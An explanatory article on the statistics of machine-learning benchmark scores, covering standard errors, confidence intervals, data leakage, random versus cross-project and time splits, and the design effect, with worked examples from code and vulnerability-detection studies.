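# How benchmark scores vary with the data split and the dataset version

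## What a benchmark score estimates and why it has a margin of error

In machine learning, a benchmark is a collection of tasks with known answers and a rule for scoring attempts at them. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods on the same tasks, and the method with the highest score counts as the best. But the score also depends on how the researchers divided the data between training and testing, on random choices during training, and on which release of the dataset they used. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) estimated the part of this variation that is due to chance and found it about as large as the improvements between successive published records. To compare a method that scores 81% with one that scores 79%, a reader therefore needs to know what each score estimates and how far off it could be.

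### Splits, folds and seeds

Suppose a team wants a program that flags faulty functions (a function is a short, named piece of source code). The team collects 20 functions, five from each of four software projects: a web server, a spreadsheet, a chess engine and a photo editor. An experienced programmer labels each function "faulty" or "sound". Each labelled function is an item, an example that gets its own score.

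If the team trained its program on all 20 items and then tested it on the same 20, a program that had memorised the labels would score 100%. So the team holds some items back as test data and trains the program on the rest, the training data. A split is one such division of the dataset. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* states the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

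Suppose the split puts 16 functions in training and 4 in test, and the program labels 3 of the 4 correctly. Its score is 75%, but one more correct answer would have made it 100%, and one fewer would have made it 50%. K-fold cross-validation uses all 20 functions as test items, each time for a program that had not trained on them. The team shuffles the functions and divides them into K equal parts called folds, so with K = 5, each fold holds four functions. The team trains a program on four of the folds, tests it on the remaining one, and repeats this until every fold has been the test part once. If the five rounds give 3, 4, 2, 3 and 3 correct answers, the total is 15 out of 20, which is again 75%.

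The shuffle and most training use random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting number called the seed. Reusing the seed reproduces the same shuffle, while changing it puts the functions into different folds and usually changes the five counts. A plain shuffle also does not take into account where a function came from, so chess-engine functions can end up in both the training and test sets.

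### A trained model and a learning algorithm

The five rounds produced five different programs, and the 75% describes the procedure that made them, not any one program. A trained model is one fixed result of training, which anyone can score again without further training. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns training data into a trained model, including tuning (the search for good settings). *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) counts tuning, early stopping and the choice among saved versions of a model as parts of the procedure, provided that all of them use only the training data.

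Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, describes two companies that need to estimate different things. One sells an instrument for classifying blood cells with a single trained model built in, and wants to know how accurate that model is. The other sells an e-mail program with a junk filter that keeps learning from the messages each user flags. It has to choose a learning algorithm, so it needs to know how good the resulting filters are on average.

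Both quantities have exact definitions. Let $s(m,z)$ be the score of trained model $m$ on item $z$, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that items come at random from some large population, such as all the functions the team might ever want to check. The expected score of the trained model is its average over that population:

$$S(m) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\,[\,s(m,z)\,]$$

A learning algorithm $A$ takes a training set $D$ of $n$ items and a seed $r$, and returns a trained model $A(D,r)$. Its expected score averages over the training sets and the seeds as well:

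$$S_n(A) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\,[\,S(A(D,r))\,]$$

The definition includes $n$ because most algorithms do better with more data. In the example, each round trained on 16 of the team's 20 functions, so the 75% estimates $S_{16}(A)$. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that cross-validation therefore tends to make an algorithm look slightly worse than it would be with all the data.

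After cross-validation, the team would normally train once more on all 20 functions and use the resulting program. The 75% estimates the average accuracy over many training sets, rather than the accuracy of that particular program. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, studied this distinction for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, with normally distributed noise. They proved that, given the input features, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the particular model fitted to the data. The estimate therefore can't be used to tell whether a lucky draw of training data has produced an unusually good model. The proof covers only the linear case, but they also cite earlier work in which the estimate tracked the error of the fitted model only weakly.

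A trained model's score on a separate test set estimates $S(m)$ directly. The score also estimates $S_n(A)$, but less precisely, because it comes from a single training set and a single seed. A claim in a paper that a method is better is usually about $S_n(A)$, whereas a buyer choosing between two finished language models cares about $S(m)$.

### Four reasons a score moves

The most obvious reason a score has a margin of error is the choice of test items. A model that would get 75% of all functions right may, by chance, be tested on four easy ones and score higher. The effect of chance shrinks as the test set grows.

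The training data also depend on chance. If the team had picked 16 other functions, the algorithm would have produced a different model. Some algorithms are especially sensitive to such differences. Dietterich gives the example of decision trees, which classify an item through a series of simple questions and can change a great deal when a few training items are added or deleted.

Random choices in training also affect scores. A neural network starts from random weights and goes through its training items in a random order, and the search for good settings is often partly random. Bouthillier and colleagues varied the choice of data and random factors like these one at a time, and the choice of data changed scores the most. Scores can also vary after training if a model's answers differ from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts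 by AI agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, a setting that is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

Changes to the dataset or the harness can shift scores systematically. The harness is the software that presents items to a model, runs its output and computes the score. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. They released the repaired tasks as version 2.1. Across 19 agents, scores rose by as much as 12 points, while the ranking stayed almost the same. Because the increase came from changes to the tasks rather than improvements in the agents, extra runs on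 version 2.0 would not have averaged it away.

Chance and systematic error are not always easy to separate. Many benchmarks have a standard split, one published split that everybody uses. Its test items may have been drawn at random, but they are now the same for everyone, so rerunning the benchmark cannot show how much the draw raised or lowered scores. Dietterich lists random labelling errors among the sources of variation and notes that if 5% of the test labels are wrong at random, no algorithm can be expected to score above 95%. In a published dataset, those errors are similarly fixed until a new release corrects them, which changes every score at once.

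### The binomial standard error

For the first of these causes, the luck of the test items, there is a short formula. Take a trained model with expected score $p$ and test it on $n$ items drawn independently from the population. Let $X_i$ be 1 if the model gets item $i$ right and 0 if not. The average value of $X_i$ is $p$. With probability $p$ it lies $1-p$ above that average, and with probability $1-p$ it lies $p$ below, so its variance (the mean squared distance from the average) is

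$$\mathrm{Var}(X_i) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

Variances of independent quantities add up, so the number of correct answers has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that number divided by $n$, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. This leaves $p(1-p)/n$. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the value it estimates:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

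Because $p$ is unknown, evaluators estimate the standard error by using the observed score in place of $p$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under every score. If items can earn partial credit, the standard error is estimated as the standard deviation of the item scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 items. For a model that solves 400 of them, $p$ is 0.8, $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, and 0.16/500 is 0.00032. The square root is 0.0179, so the score's standard deviation is 1.8 percentage points, or about nine items. With this many items the score follows a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 80% plus or minus 3.5 points, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

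| Items | Standard error at a score of 80% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | ± 7.8 points |
| 500 | 1.8 points | ± 3.5 points |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | ± 1.8 points |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | ± 0.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The margin is widest for a score of 50% and narrows towards 0% and 100%. The team's first test part has four functions, which gives a standard error of 22 points, too large to conclude much from the score.

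The formula works well in practice, even for neural networks. Bouthillier and colleagues compared it with the spread from repeatedly resampling the data in three classification tasks, and the two agreed closely. However, it needs a fair number of independent items. Twenty functions from one project provide less information than twenty from twenty projects, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, intervals of this kind with a nominal level of 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. The formula also gives a standard error of zero when a model solves 20 items out of 20. For right-or-wrong items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a simple Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an older formula that common statistics software includes. The Wilson interval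 runs from 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20, and from 76.3% to 83.3% for 400 out of 500. With 500 items, the choice of method hardly matters.

### What a confidence interval means

The 95% describes the method used to calculate the interval. If many evaluators each drew 500 fresh items, tested the same model and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the model's expected score. Any one interval either contains it or does not. People often misread "76.5% to 83.5%" as a 95% probability that the expected score lies in that range. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that such a probability also requires a prior distribution, which specifies how plausible each value was before the test.

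Training in statistics does not seem to prevent the mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students and professionals read such results in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Many researchers also expect 95% of repeat measurements to fall inside the first 95% interval. The true figure is about 83%, because both measurements have error. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as that of one score, so 1.96 standard errors of one score equal only 1.39 standard errors of the difference, and 83% of a normal distribution lies within 1.39 standard deviations of its mean. A second team testing the same model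 on 500 new items should therefore expect to score outside the first team's interval about one time in six.

The margin of error also depends on what the score is used to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The binomial formula gives the margin for generalized accuracy. That margin is too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed and only the model's answers can vary. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, its benchmark accuracy has no margin of error. Most people who quote a score want to describe performance on tasks beyond the test set, so for them the wider interval is the right one.

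Even the wider interval is too narrow for a claim about a learning algorithm, because it is computed from a single trained model and does not account for variation across training sets or training seeds. It also does not account for changes to the dataset or harness. On the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, the binomial margin for one run is at most 10.4 points either way. The release note for Terminal-Bench 2.1 (2026) reports gains of up to 12.1 points from repaired tasks, with the largest for the coding agent Claude Code running the model Opus 4.6.

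## Choosing what to keep apart: items, projects or time periods

The expected scores defined above are averages over a population of items, and the split determines which population the test items represent. The team with 20 functions could hold back four at random. It could instead hold back all five chess-engine functions and train on the 15 from the other projects, or train on the functions that existed in January and test on those written later. The same learning algorithm can get very different scores on these three splits, and all three scores can be correct because each estimates performance on a different population of code.

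### Three rules and their uses

Each item $z$ belongs to a project $g(z)$ and appeared on a date $t(z)$. A random split, like the team's plain shuffle, uses neither. A cross-project split puts each project entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so $g(z) \neq g(z')$ for every training item $z$ and every test item $z'$. In a time split, every training item appeared before every test item, so $t(z) < t(z')$.

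Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization*, match each way of splitting the data to a use. They imagine a developer, Alice, who wants a model to write comments for her code. If she has already commented part of her project, the model can learn from those comments and fill in the rest, as in a random split. If her project has no comments, the model has to learn from other people's projects, as in a cross-project split. Alice might also download a trained model and use it for months on new code. That model may have trained on older code from her project but not on anything she has written since, as in a time split.

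| Use | Split | What the model can learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Filling gaps in a known project | Random | The same project and others, at any date |
| Entering a new project | Cross-project | Other projects only, at any date |
| Working on future code | Time | Earlier code from any project |

The random split is an imperfect match for its use because, after a shuffle, new code from project A can help predict old code in project B while new code from B helps predict old code in A, which would not happen to any real user. Some uses also need two restrictions at once. For example, a security firm that will scan a new customer's code next year needs test projects that are absent from training and test items that are newer than the training data. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) makes this point about detectors of vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit). A good score on a random or cross-project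 split does not show that a detector can find vulnerabilities disclosed after its training data, so the paper adds a separate test set of later ones.

### How information leaks from test to training

Leakage occurs when the training data contain information about the test items that the model would not have in real use. Exact copies are the simplest case. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) counted duplicates in the data behind several published detectors and found that they made up 62% to 69% of two collections. Preprocessing can create duplicates. Some detectors cut functions into slices and replace variable names with placeholders, which can make different pieces of code look identical. In a dataset that Chakraborty and colleagues built from the Chromium browser and Debian Linux, this preprocessing raised the share of duplicates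 from 0.6% to about 26%. A search for copies should therefore come after preprocessing.

Near-duplicates cause the same problem, and they can favour one model over another. *Refnd* (2026) reports results for two models that predicted how strongly peptides (short chains of amino acids) act against microbes. Under random splits, the correlation between predicted and measured strength averaged 0.599 for a linear model and 0.664 for a small neural network. In one such split, 231 test peptides had no close relative in the training set, and on those the correlations were 0.448 and 0.498. The neural network's lead shrank from 0.065 under the random split to 0.022 when there was less leakage.

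Items can also share information without looking alike. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, predicted how soon programmers would remove individual lines from 120 software projects. The measure was concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. Gurov kept the model and the lines fixed and changed only the split:

- With every file wholly in training or wholly in test, concordance was 0.83.
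- With every commit (a set of changes that a programmer saves together) or every directory on one side, it was about 0.75.
- With training on the past and testing on the following half-year, it was 0.72.
- With every project on one side, it was lower still.

The first two figures are averages over five draws of each split, so they do not depend on a single shuffle. The model used only information available when a programmer added the line, so its inputs did not directly reveal the future. But lines from the same commit tend to last for similar lengths of time, and a split by file puts some of them in training and others in test. Programmers also delete lines in groups, but keeping those groups together in the split lowered concordance only to 0.77, so Gurov gives more weight to the lines' origin in the same commit.

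Project style is another source of leakage. Suppose four of the team's five chess-engine functions are faulty, but only one of the five from the photo editor is. A model could learn to recognise chess code by names such as "board" and "move" and flag all of it. 80% of its flags would be correct, even though it had not learned to recognise any faults. That shortcut would help with later work on the same chess engine but not with a new project. In one of Gurov's test periods, a single project accounted for 37.5% of the deletions. When that project was excluded, concordance for predicting deletions fell from 0.68–0.69 to 0.59–0.61.

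Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) removed this shortcut in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* by using only pairs made up of a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Half the functions in every project are then vulnerable, so recognising the project does not help. They trained a model once and tested it on several groups of pairs. It classified both members of a pair correctly 39.5% of the time on familiar kinds of code, 18.9% on unseen projects and 19.8% on vulnerabilities from a later year. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

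Accuracy on single functions was 51.7% for the unseen projects and 57.4% for the later vulnerabilities. Ievtushenko and colleagues conclude that a change of project hurts performance more than the passage of time. However, the two groups contain only about 148 and 121 pairs. The difference of 5.7 points has a standard error of about 4.3 points by the binomial formula, so it could easily be due to chance. The drop from familiar code to either group is much too large to be due to chance.

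### When the split changes the winner

Nie and colleagues were the first to compare all three rules for code summarisation, the task of describing code in words. Of 18 earlier papers, 15 had used random splits, 4 had used cross-project splits (at least one used both), and none had used a time split.

Their data came from 160 Java projects. For the time split, they trained on methods (Java's term for functions) from before 2019, tuned on those from 2019 and tested on those from 2020. They cut all training sets to 50,879 methods so that no rule benefited from more data. To compare two rules, they used only the test methods that both rules shared, which made the test equally hard for both. They trained each model three times with different seeds.

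One of the tasks was to suggest a name for a method. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If the true name is "get file size" and the model suggests "get size", both suggested words are correct, so precision is 1. The model found two of the three words, so recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.8. The two models in the test were Code2Vec and Code2Seq, with these F1 scores in percent:

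| Test methods common to | Training data from | Code2Vec | Code2Seq | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and cross-project | Random | 57.9 | 46.5 | Code2Vec by 11.4 |
| Random and cross-project | Cross-project | 16.7 | 33.0 | Code2Seq by 16.3 |
| Random and time | Random | 63.7 | 46.9 | Code2Vec by 16.8 |
| Random and time | Time | 56.2 | 42.9 | Code2Vec by 13.3 |
| Cross-project and time | Cross-project | 13.0 | 28.8 | Code2Seq by 15.8 |
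| Cross-project and time | Time | 53.9 | 40.6 | Code2Vec by 13.3 |

On the same 3,344 test methods, changing the training data from a random split to a cross-project split turned Code2Vec's lead of 11.4 points into a deficit of 16.3. On the other task, writing comments, none of the three models overtook another by a statistically significant margin, but one lead disappeared. With the time split, a Transformer beat an older design called Seq2Seq by 62.1 to 59.6 on METEOR, a measure of how closely a comment matches the original. With the cross-project split, the scores were 21.6 and 21.2, which is not a significant difference.

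The reversal in method naming occurs because Code2Vec picks a complete name from its training data, while Code2Seq builds one word by word. Picking works well if the right name already occurs in the training data, and names recur often within a project. Nie and colleagues removed the 72.5% of test methods whose names also occurred in training. On the rest, Code2Seq beat Code2Vec under every rule, by 39.9 to 28.1 with random training data and by 31.9 to 12.9 with cross-project data. The reversal therefore disappears after this filtering, although Nie and colleagues write that their findings still hold.

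Code2Vec cannot produce a name it has never seen, so the filter removes every item on which the model could have been completely right. The unfiltered scores are more relevant to a developer who works in a known project, where names are reused all the time, so the filtered ranking should not be treated as the true one. The size of the swing is less certain than its direction, because Nie and colleagues varied the training seed but divided the data only once.

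### What changes over time

Nie and colleagues always got higher scores with random splits than with time splits, but this does not hold for every task. In *Preserving Order of Data When Validating Defect Prediction Models*, Falessi, Narayana and colleagues (2018) used 15 projects to test 10 methods for predicting which parts of a program contain defects. They compared shuffled 10-fold cross-validation with walk-forward, which tests on each release of a project after training on all earlier ones. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defective part above a random sound one. Cross-validation gave AUCs from 0.20 below to 0.22 above the walk-forward result, and the difference was significant in 45% of cases. Ignoring time order can therefore make a method look either worse or better than it is.

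One likely reason is that the share of defective parts changes as a project matures. Between the first and second halves of these projects' histories, the change ranged from a 75% fall to a 218% rise. The kinds of defect change too. *Two Views, One Fix* (2026) describes a time split of PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable functions, in which writes outside the allotted memory make up less than 7% of the training items but more than 16% of the test items. A low score on later code may partly reflect this different mix. A user who will face the new mix wants a score that reflects it, but a researcher studying how code ages should also report a score for each kind of vulnerability.

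Labels need dates, just as items do. If a function dates from 2018 and someone found a fault in it in 2021, a model meant to simulate one trained in 2020 should train on that function with the label "sound", because nobody had found the fault yet. The corrected label would give the model information from after 2020.

### JavaVulBench and the score of zero

Szolnoki and Antal (2026), in *JavaVulBench*, offer a benchmark with ready-made splits, so that users can test one detector under several rules. It contains 30,637 Java methods from more than 700 projects, and about 17% of the methods are vulnerable. The time split trains on vulnerabilities published before 2023 and tests on those published from July 2023 onwards. Another split holds back whole families of weaknesses. Szolnoki and Antal trained four models and report these F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 1:

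| Split | UniXcoder | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.343 | 0.341 |
| Cross-project | 0.298 | 0.000 | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Time | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.097 | 0.335 |
| Weakness family | 0.345 | 0.118 | 0.159 | not reported |

UniXcoder leads on both the random split and the cross-project split, but its score drops from 0.446 to 0.298. CodeBERT is a close second on the random split and scores zero on the cross-project split. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B is last on the random split, by only 0.002, but first by a wide margin on the time split.

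A score of exactly zero looks like a complete failure, but it comes from the way F1 treats a fixed threshold. Let $TP$ be the number of vulnerable methods that a detector flags, $FP$ the number of sound methods it flags and $FN$ the number of vulnerable methods it misses. The formula for F1 then becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Each model gives every method a score between 0 and 1, and the harness flags the method if the score is at least 0.5. On the cross-project split, CodeBERT scored every vulnerable method below 0.5, so $TP$ and F1 were both 0. F1 can be 0 even when a model separates vulnerable methods from sound ones perfectly. If a model gives every vulnerable method 0.4 and every sound method 0.1, its F1 is 0 with a threshold of 0.5 and 1 with a threshold of 0.3.

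Szolnoki and Antal also report PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. On the cross-project split it was 0.347 for CodeBERT and 0.346 for UniXcoder. The two models therefore ranked methods about equally well by this measure, and the gap of 0.298 in F1 came from where the threshold was set. Choosing the threshold on separate validation projects might have closed much of the gap.

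F1 also depends on the share of test methods that are vulnerable. A detector that flags half of all vulnerable methods and a tenth of all sound ones has an F1 of 0.53 if 20% of the test methods are vulnerable, but 0.42 if only 10% are. Two splits can therefore give the same detector different F1 scores just because their shares of vulnerable methods differ.

The time split has another weakness for large language models, which may already have seen the test cases in the public code they were trained on. Szolnoki and Antal found that, of 12,139 test methods, 1,516 had vulnerabilities that became public before GPT-4o's training cutoff, and 7,194 had vulnerabilities that became public before Claude Sonnet 4's. In a sample of 200 methods, leaving out cases from before each model's cutoff raised Claude Sonnet 4's F1 from 0.444 to 0.480 but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 0.302 to 0.286. These results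 show no clear sign of memorisation, but the sample is too small to rule it out. The dataset ends in 2025, so it has no cases recent enough to test a model with a 2026 cutoff in this way.

### Separating the rule from the luck of the draw

Szolnoki and Antal conclude that the choice of split has a large effect on scores in Java. The experiments by Nie and colleagues and by Gurov make this plausible, but JavaVulBench cannot show how large the effect is. It provides one draw of each split. Write $\mu_r$ for a model's average score over all possible draws under rule $r$, and $\delta_r$ for the luck of the particular draw. The measured drop from the random to the cross-project split is then

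$$(\mu_{\text{random}} - \mu_{\text{cross}}) + (\delta_{\text{random}} - \delta_{\text{cross}}),$$

and a single draw of each cannot separate the two parts. Suppose that scores under each rule have a standard deviation of 5 points from draw to draw. The luck term then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 5^2} = 7.1$ points, and GraphCodeBERT's drop of 8.7 points would be unremarkable. With five independent draws per rule, the figure would fall to 3.2 points. The 5 points are only an assumption, but a modest one: Gurov's concordance for removed lines ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five cutoff dates, depending on which projects were removing code at the time.

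All four models lost points on the cross-project split, but these losses are not independent evidence because all four models used the same draw. An unusually hard set of test projects would have lowered all four scores together. The test sets also contain different items, with 4,167 methods in the cross-project split and 12,139 in the time split, whereas Nie and colleagues compared rules on the same items. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B ranked first on the time split, but the comparison should be repeated with other cutoff dates before anyone uses that ranking to choose a model.

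Szolnoki and Antal write that their results reproduce the gap of 15 to 40 points that Chakraborty and colleagues found for C and C++. Only DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B's drop, 27.9 points, is within that range. UniXcoder's drop of 14.8 points and GraphCodeBERT's of 8.7 are smaller, and CodeBERT's drop of 42.2 points is larger only because of the threshold.

The comparison also rests on a misreading of Chakraborty and colleagues, who changed the dataset and did not compare random with cross-project splits. They ran 30 random splits and switched from the mostly artificial examples on which earlier papers had tested their detectors to code from real projects. F1 fell by an average of 73% of its original value when they used the detectors unchanged, and by 54% when they retrained them.

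The cause of the drop in JavaVulBench is also uncertain. Szolnoki and Antal attribute it to near-duplicate methods from the same project. Their benchmark includes a split that should remove near-duplicates, but they note that it is currently equivalent to the random split, so it cannot show how much of the drop comes from copied code and how much from project style.

### A procedure for choosing the split

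1. Write down which code will exist when the model is trained and which code the model will then work on. Choose the matching rule from the table of uses, and combine two rules if the model will work on future code in new projects.
2. Find groups of items with a common origin, such as a vulnerable function and its repaired version, or all functions from one commit. Keep each group on one side of the split, even a random one, unless the model would have the other members in real use. *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) uses a cross-project split, keeps both versions of a function together and retains only one function from each repair commit.
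3. Search for copies and near-copies after preprocessing, and report how many there are. Remove test items that have copies in the training data if the model would not meet such copies in use. If that is uncertain, report the score with and without them.
4. Set the threshold and all other settings on validation data, and divide these from the training data by the same rule as the test data. Report the share of positive items in each part, and a measure such as PR-AUC that does not depend on one threshold.
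5. Draw several splits under the chosen rule, or use several cutoff dates, and run every method on the same ones. Report the spread as well as the average.
6. To measure the effect of the rule itself, give all rules equally large training sets and score the models on shared test items.
7. If the model will have more than one use, report a score for each. Where the ranking changes, as it did for Code2Vec and Code2Seq, name the better method for each use instead of an overall winner.

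## Folds made of whole projects

In a cross-project split, the score depends on which projects end up in the test set. A fold with four projects is a sample of only four projects, even if they supply thousands of items. Two cross-project splits of the same dataset can therefore give very different scores, and the binomial standard error is much too small to explain the difference.

### How projects differ

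In *Studying Just-In-Time Defect Prediction using Cross-Project Models*, Kamei, Fukushima and colleagues measured how much scores vary with the choice of training and test projects. Their models predicted whether a change to a program would introduce a defect. The data came from 11 open-source projects, including Mozilla, with 98,275 changes, of which 5% introduced a defect, and Rhino, with 2,955, of which 44% did. They trained a model on each project and tested it on each of the other ten, which gave 110 scores. On the build tool Maven-2, the model trained on Eclipse Platform had an AUC of 0.79, but the one trained on Bugzilla had 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

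The test project and the training project both contribute to the swing in AUC. Averaged over the ten training projects, the AUC ranged from 0.61 on Gimp to 0.72 on Mozilla. Averaged over the ten test projects, it ranged from 0.55 for the model trained on Bugzilla to 0.71 for the one trained on Mozilla. Pooling the training data of several projects helped, and Kamei and colleagues could then no longer distinguish cross-project scores from those of models trained and tested on the same project. But pooling cannot make the test projects equally hard. Even when the training and test data came from the same project, the AUC ranged from 0.74 on Ruby on Rails to 0.83 on Maven-2.

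Some of the differences in difficulty come from the test set-up. Rao and Chimalakonda (2026), in *Cross-Project Bug Localization*, compared three models that read a bug report and rank a project's files by how likely they are to contain the bug. For each report, all three ranked the same 300 files, which a search program had picked. The right file was among the 300 for every report from the project xarray, but for only 31.3% of the reports from Ansible, so no model could score well on Ansible. Scoring can also be stricter for some projects than for others. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an attempt to strengthen the tests that decide whether an answer counts as correct in SWE-bench Verified. The attempt succeeded for 28% of the items from scikit-learn and 82% of those from Astropy. In *SWE-QA* (2025), a set of questions about code, average scores ranged from 62.0 points on Pylint to 75.4 on Flask.

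The share of positive items varies even more. *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models* (Bangash, Sahar and colleagues, 2020) lists the releases in a widely used defect dataset. In Camel 1.0, 4% of the items are defective, and in Xalan 2.7, 99% are. This share alone can move F1 across almost its whole range. A rule that flags every item has an F1 of $2\pi/(1+\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive items, so it scores 0.07 on Camel 1.0 and 0.99 on Xalan 2.7. The share can also change greatly between releases of the same project, since only 15% of the items in Xalan 2.4 are defective.

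### The design effect

Items from the same project tend to be easy or hard together, so each additional item from a project adds less information than an item from a new project. Suppose a benchmark has $k$ projects with $m$ items each, so $n = km$ items in all. As in the binomial formula, the result on each item has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the results on two items from the same project. Their covariance is $r\sigma^2$, and the covariance between results from different projects is zero.

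The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are $n$ variances. Each item also has $m-1$ partners in its own project, which adds $n(m-1)$ covariances. The score is the sum divided by $n$, so its variance is

$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(m-1)\,r\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[\,1+(m-1)r\,].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces it to the statistician Leslie Kish, who proposed it in 1965 for surveys that sample several people from each neighbourhood. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

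$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

If 2,000 items come from 20 projects of 100 items each and $r = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 99 \times 0.1 = 10.9$ and the effective sample size is about 183. At a success rate of 30%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point for 2,000 items, but the correct figure is $\sqrt{10.9} = 3.3$ times as large, or 3.4 points.

A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it corresponds to large differences between projects. For right-or-wrong items, $r$ is the variance of the projects' true success rates divided by $p(1-p)$. With $p = 0.3$ and $r = 0.1$, that variance is 0.021, and its square root is 14.5 points. Typical projects would then have success rates between about 16% and 44%. The results for other values of $r$ are:

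| Correlation within a project | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,000 | 1.0 point |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 1,005 | 1.4 points |
| 0.05 | 6.0 | 336 | 2.5 points |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 183 | 3.4 points |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 65 | 5.7 points |
| 1 | 100.0 | 20 | 10.2 points |

Adding more items from the same projects hardly increases the effective sample size, which approaches $k/r$ (200 in this example) as $m$ grows. Doubling the items per project to 200 raises it from 183 to 191, whereas doubling the number of projects to 40 raises it to 367.

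The correlation can be very high if items are variants of one another. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models choose the right maintenance action for industrial equipment, and about 45 of its questions come from each rule. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule averaged 0.896, which gives a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample size of 127 to 133. For a model that scores 75%, the 95% margin of error grows from 1.2 points to 7.5. Three leading models scored within one point of each other, and none of the closest pairs differed significantly when the analysis used rules as the units. Functions from one software project are less alike than variants of one question, so a lower $r$ is more plausible for them.

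Anglin simulated what happens when evaluators ignore the correlation. In the simulation, 5 to 50 people each wrote about 30 texts, and $r$ was about 0.1. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only about 65% of the time. The design effect corrects most of this error, but with few groups the estimate of the spread between them is unreliable. Anglin therefore also replaces 1.96 with the matching value from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. That value is 2.09 for 20 projects and 2.78 for five. In the 20-project example, the 95% interval is 30% plus or minus 7.1 points, compared with 2.0 points from the binomial formula.

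The wider margin applies to claims about new projects. A company that will use a tool only on its own 20 projects does not need to allow for chance in which projects were sampled. The margin can also be narrower when comparing two methods on the same projects. If both score low on Ansible, Ansible's difficulty cancels out of the difference, so the evaluator should calculate $r$ from the item-by-item differences between the methods.

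### Averages over items and over projects

Real projects are rarely the same size. Let project $j$ have $m_j$ items and a score of $s_j$. The average over items is $\sum_j m_j s_j / n$, so each project counts in proportion to its size. The average over projects is $\sum_j s_j / k$, so all projects count equally. In this invented example, one project supplies 700 of 1,000 items:

| Project | Items | Method A | Method B |
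|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 700 | 60% | 50% |
| Spreadsheet | 100 | 20% | 40% |
| Chess engine | 100 | 30% | 40% |
| Photo editor | 100 | 10% | 30% |
| Average over items | | 48% | 46% |
| Average over projects | | 30% | 40% |

Method A leads by 2 points when scores are averaged over items, but only because of its results on the web server. Method B wins on the other three projects and leads by 10 points when scores are averaged over projects. The average over items estimates success on an item drawn from the pooled collection. For someone who wants to use a method on a new project, the average over projects is a better guide, unless the new project resembles the web server.

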